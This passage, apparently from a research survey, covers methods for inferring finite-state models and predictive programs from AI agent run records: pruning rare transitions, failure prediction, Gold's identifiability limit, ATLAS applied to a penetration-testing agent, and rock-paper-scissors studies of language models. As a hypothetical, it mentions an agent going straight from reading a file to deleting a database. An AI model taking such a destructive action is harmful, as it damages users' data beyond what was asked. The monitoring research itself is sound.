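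Removing arrows from the diagram is a particular concern for safety work, because an arrow that appears in only one run is normally removed, even if it shows an agent going straight from reading a file to deleting a database. The machines are still useful for predicting failures. Features based on them predicted failed tasks with an AUROC of up to 0.94, which means that, at best, a randomly chosen failed run received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94 percent of the time.

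E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that observed runs alone are not, in general, enough to identify the machine that produced them, because a machine that allows additional runs fits the same data. More computation can't remove this limit. A researcher who can put the agent into chosen situations can partly get around it by looking for steps the agent never takes.

*ATLAS* (2026) also learns finite-state models, but uses a language model to decide which details of a run to keep. Its proof of concept covers one agent that tests computer security by breaking into 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. The finite-state models show the agent's general strategies, which are hard to find in the raw records.

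Wang and colleagues extracted programs that predict choices, which are closer to rules for a policy. They recorded 90,000 rock-paper-scissors moves from each of several language models and compared them with 129,087 moves by 411 people. An automated search then wrote short Python programs and scored them on how well they predicted held-out moves and how hard the code would be to understand. The programs predicted better than the baseline models. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro modelled its opponent in more detail than the program for people, which fits the finding that the strongest language models won more often. Wang and colleagues caution that the programs may not correspond to the causes of the behaviour. The setting is also very simple, with three possible moves per round and a history that the program can read exactly, whereas a coding agent chooses among all the text it could write.
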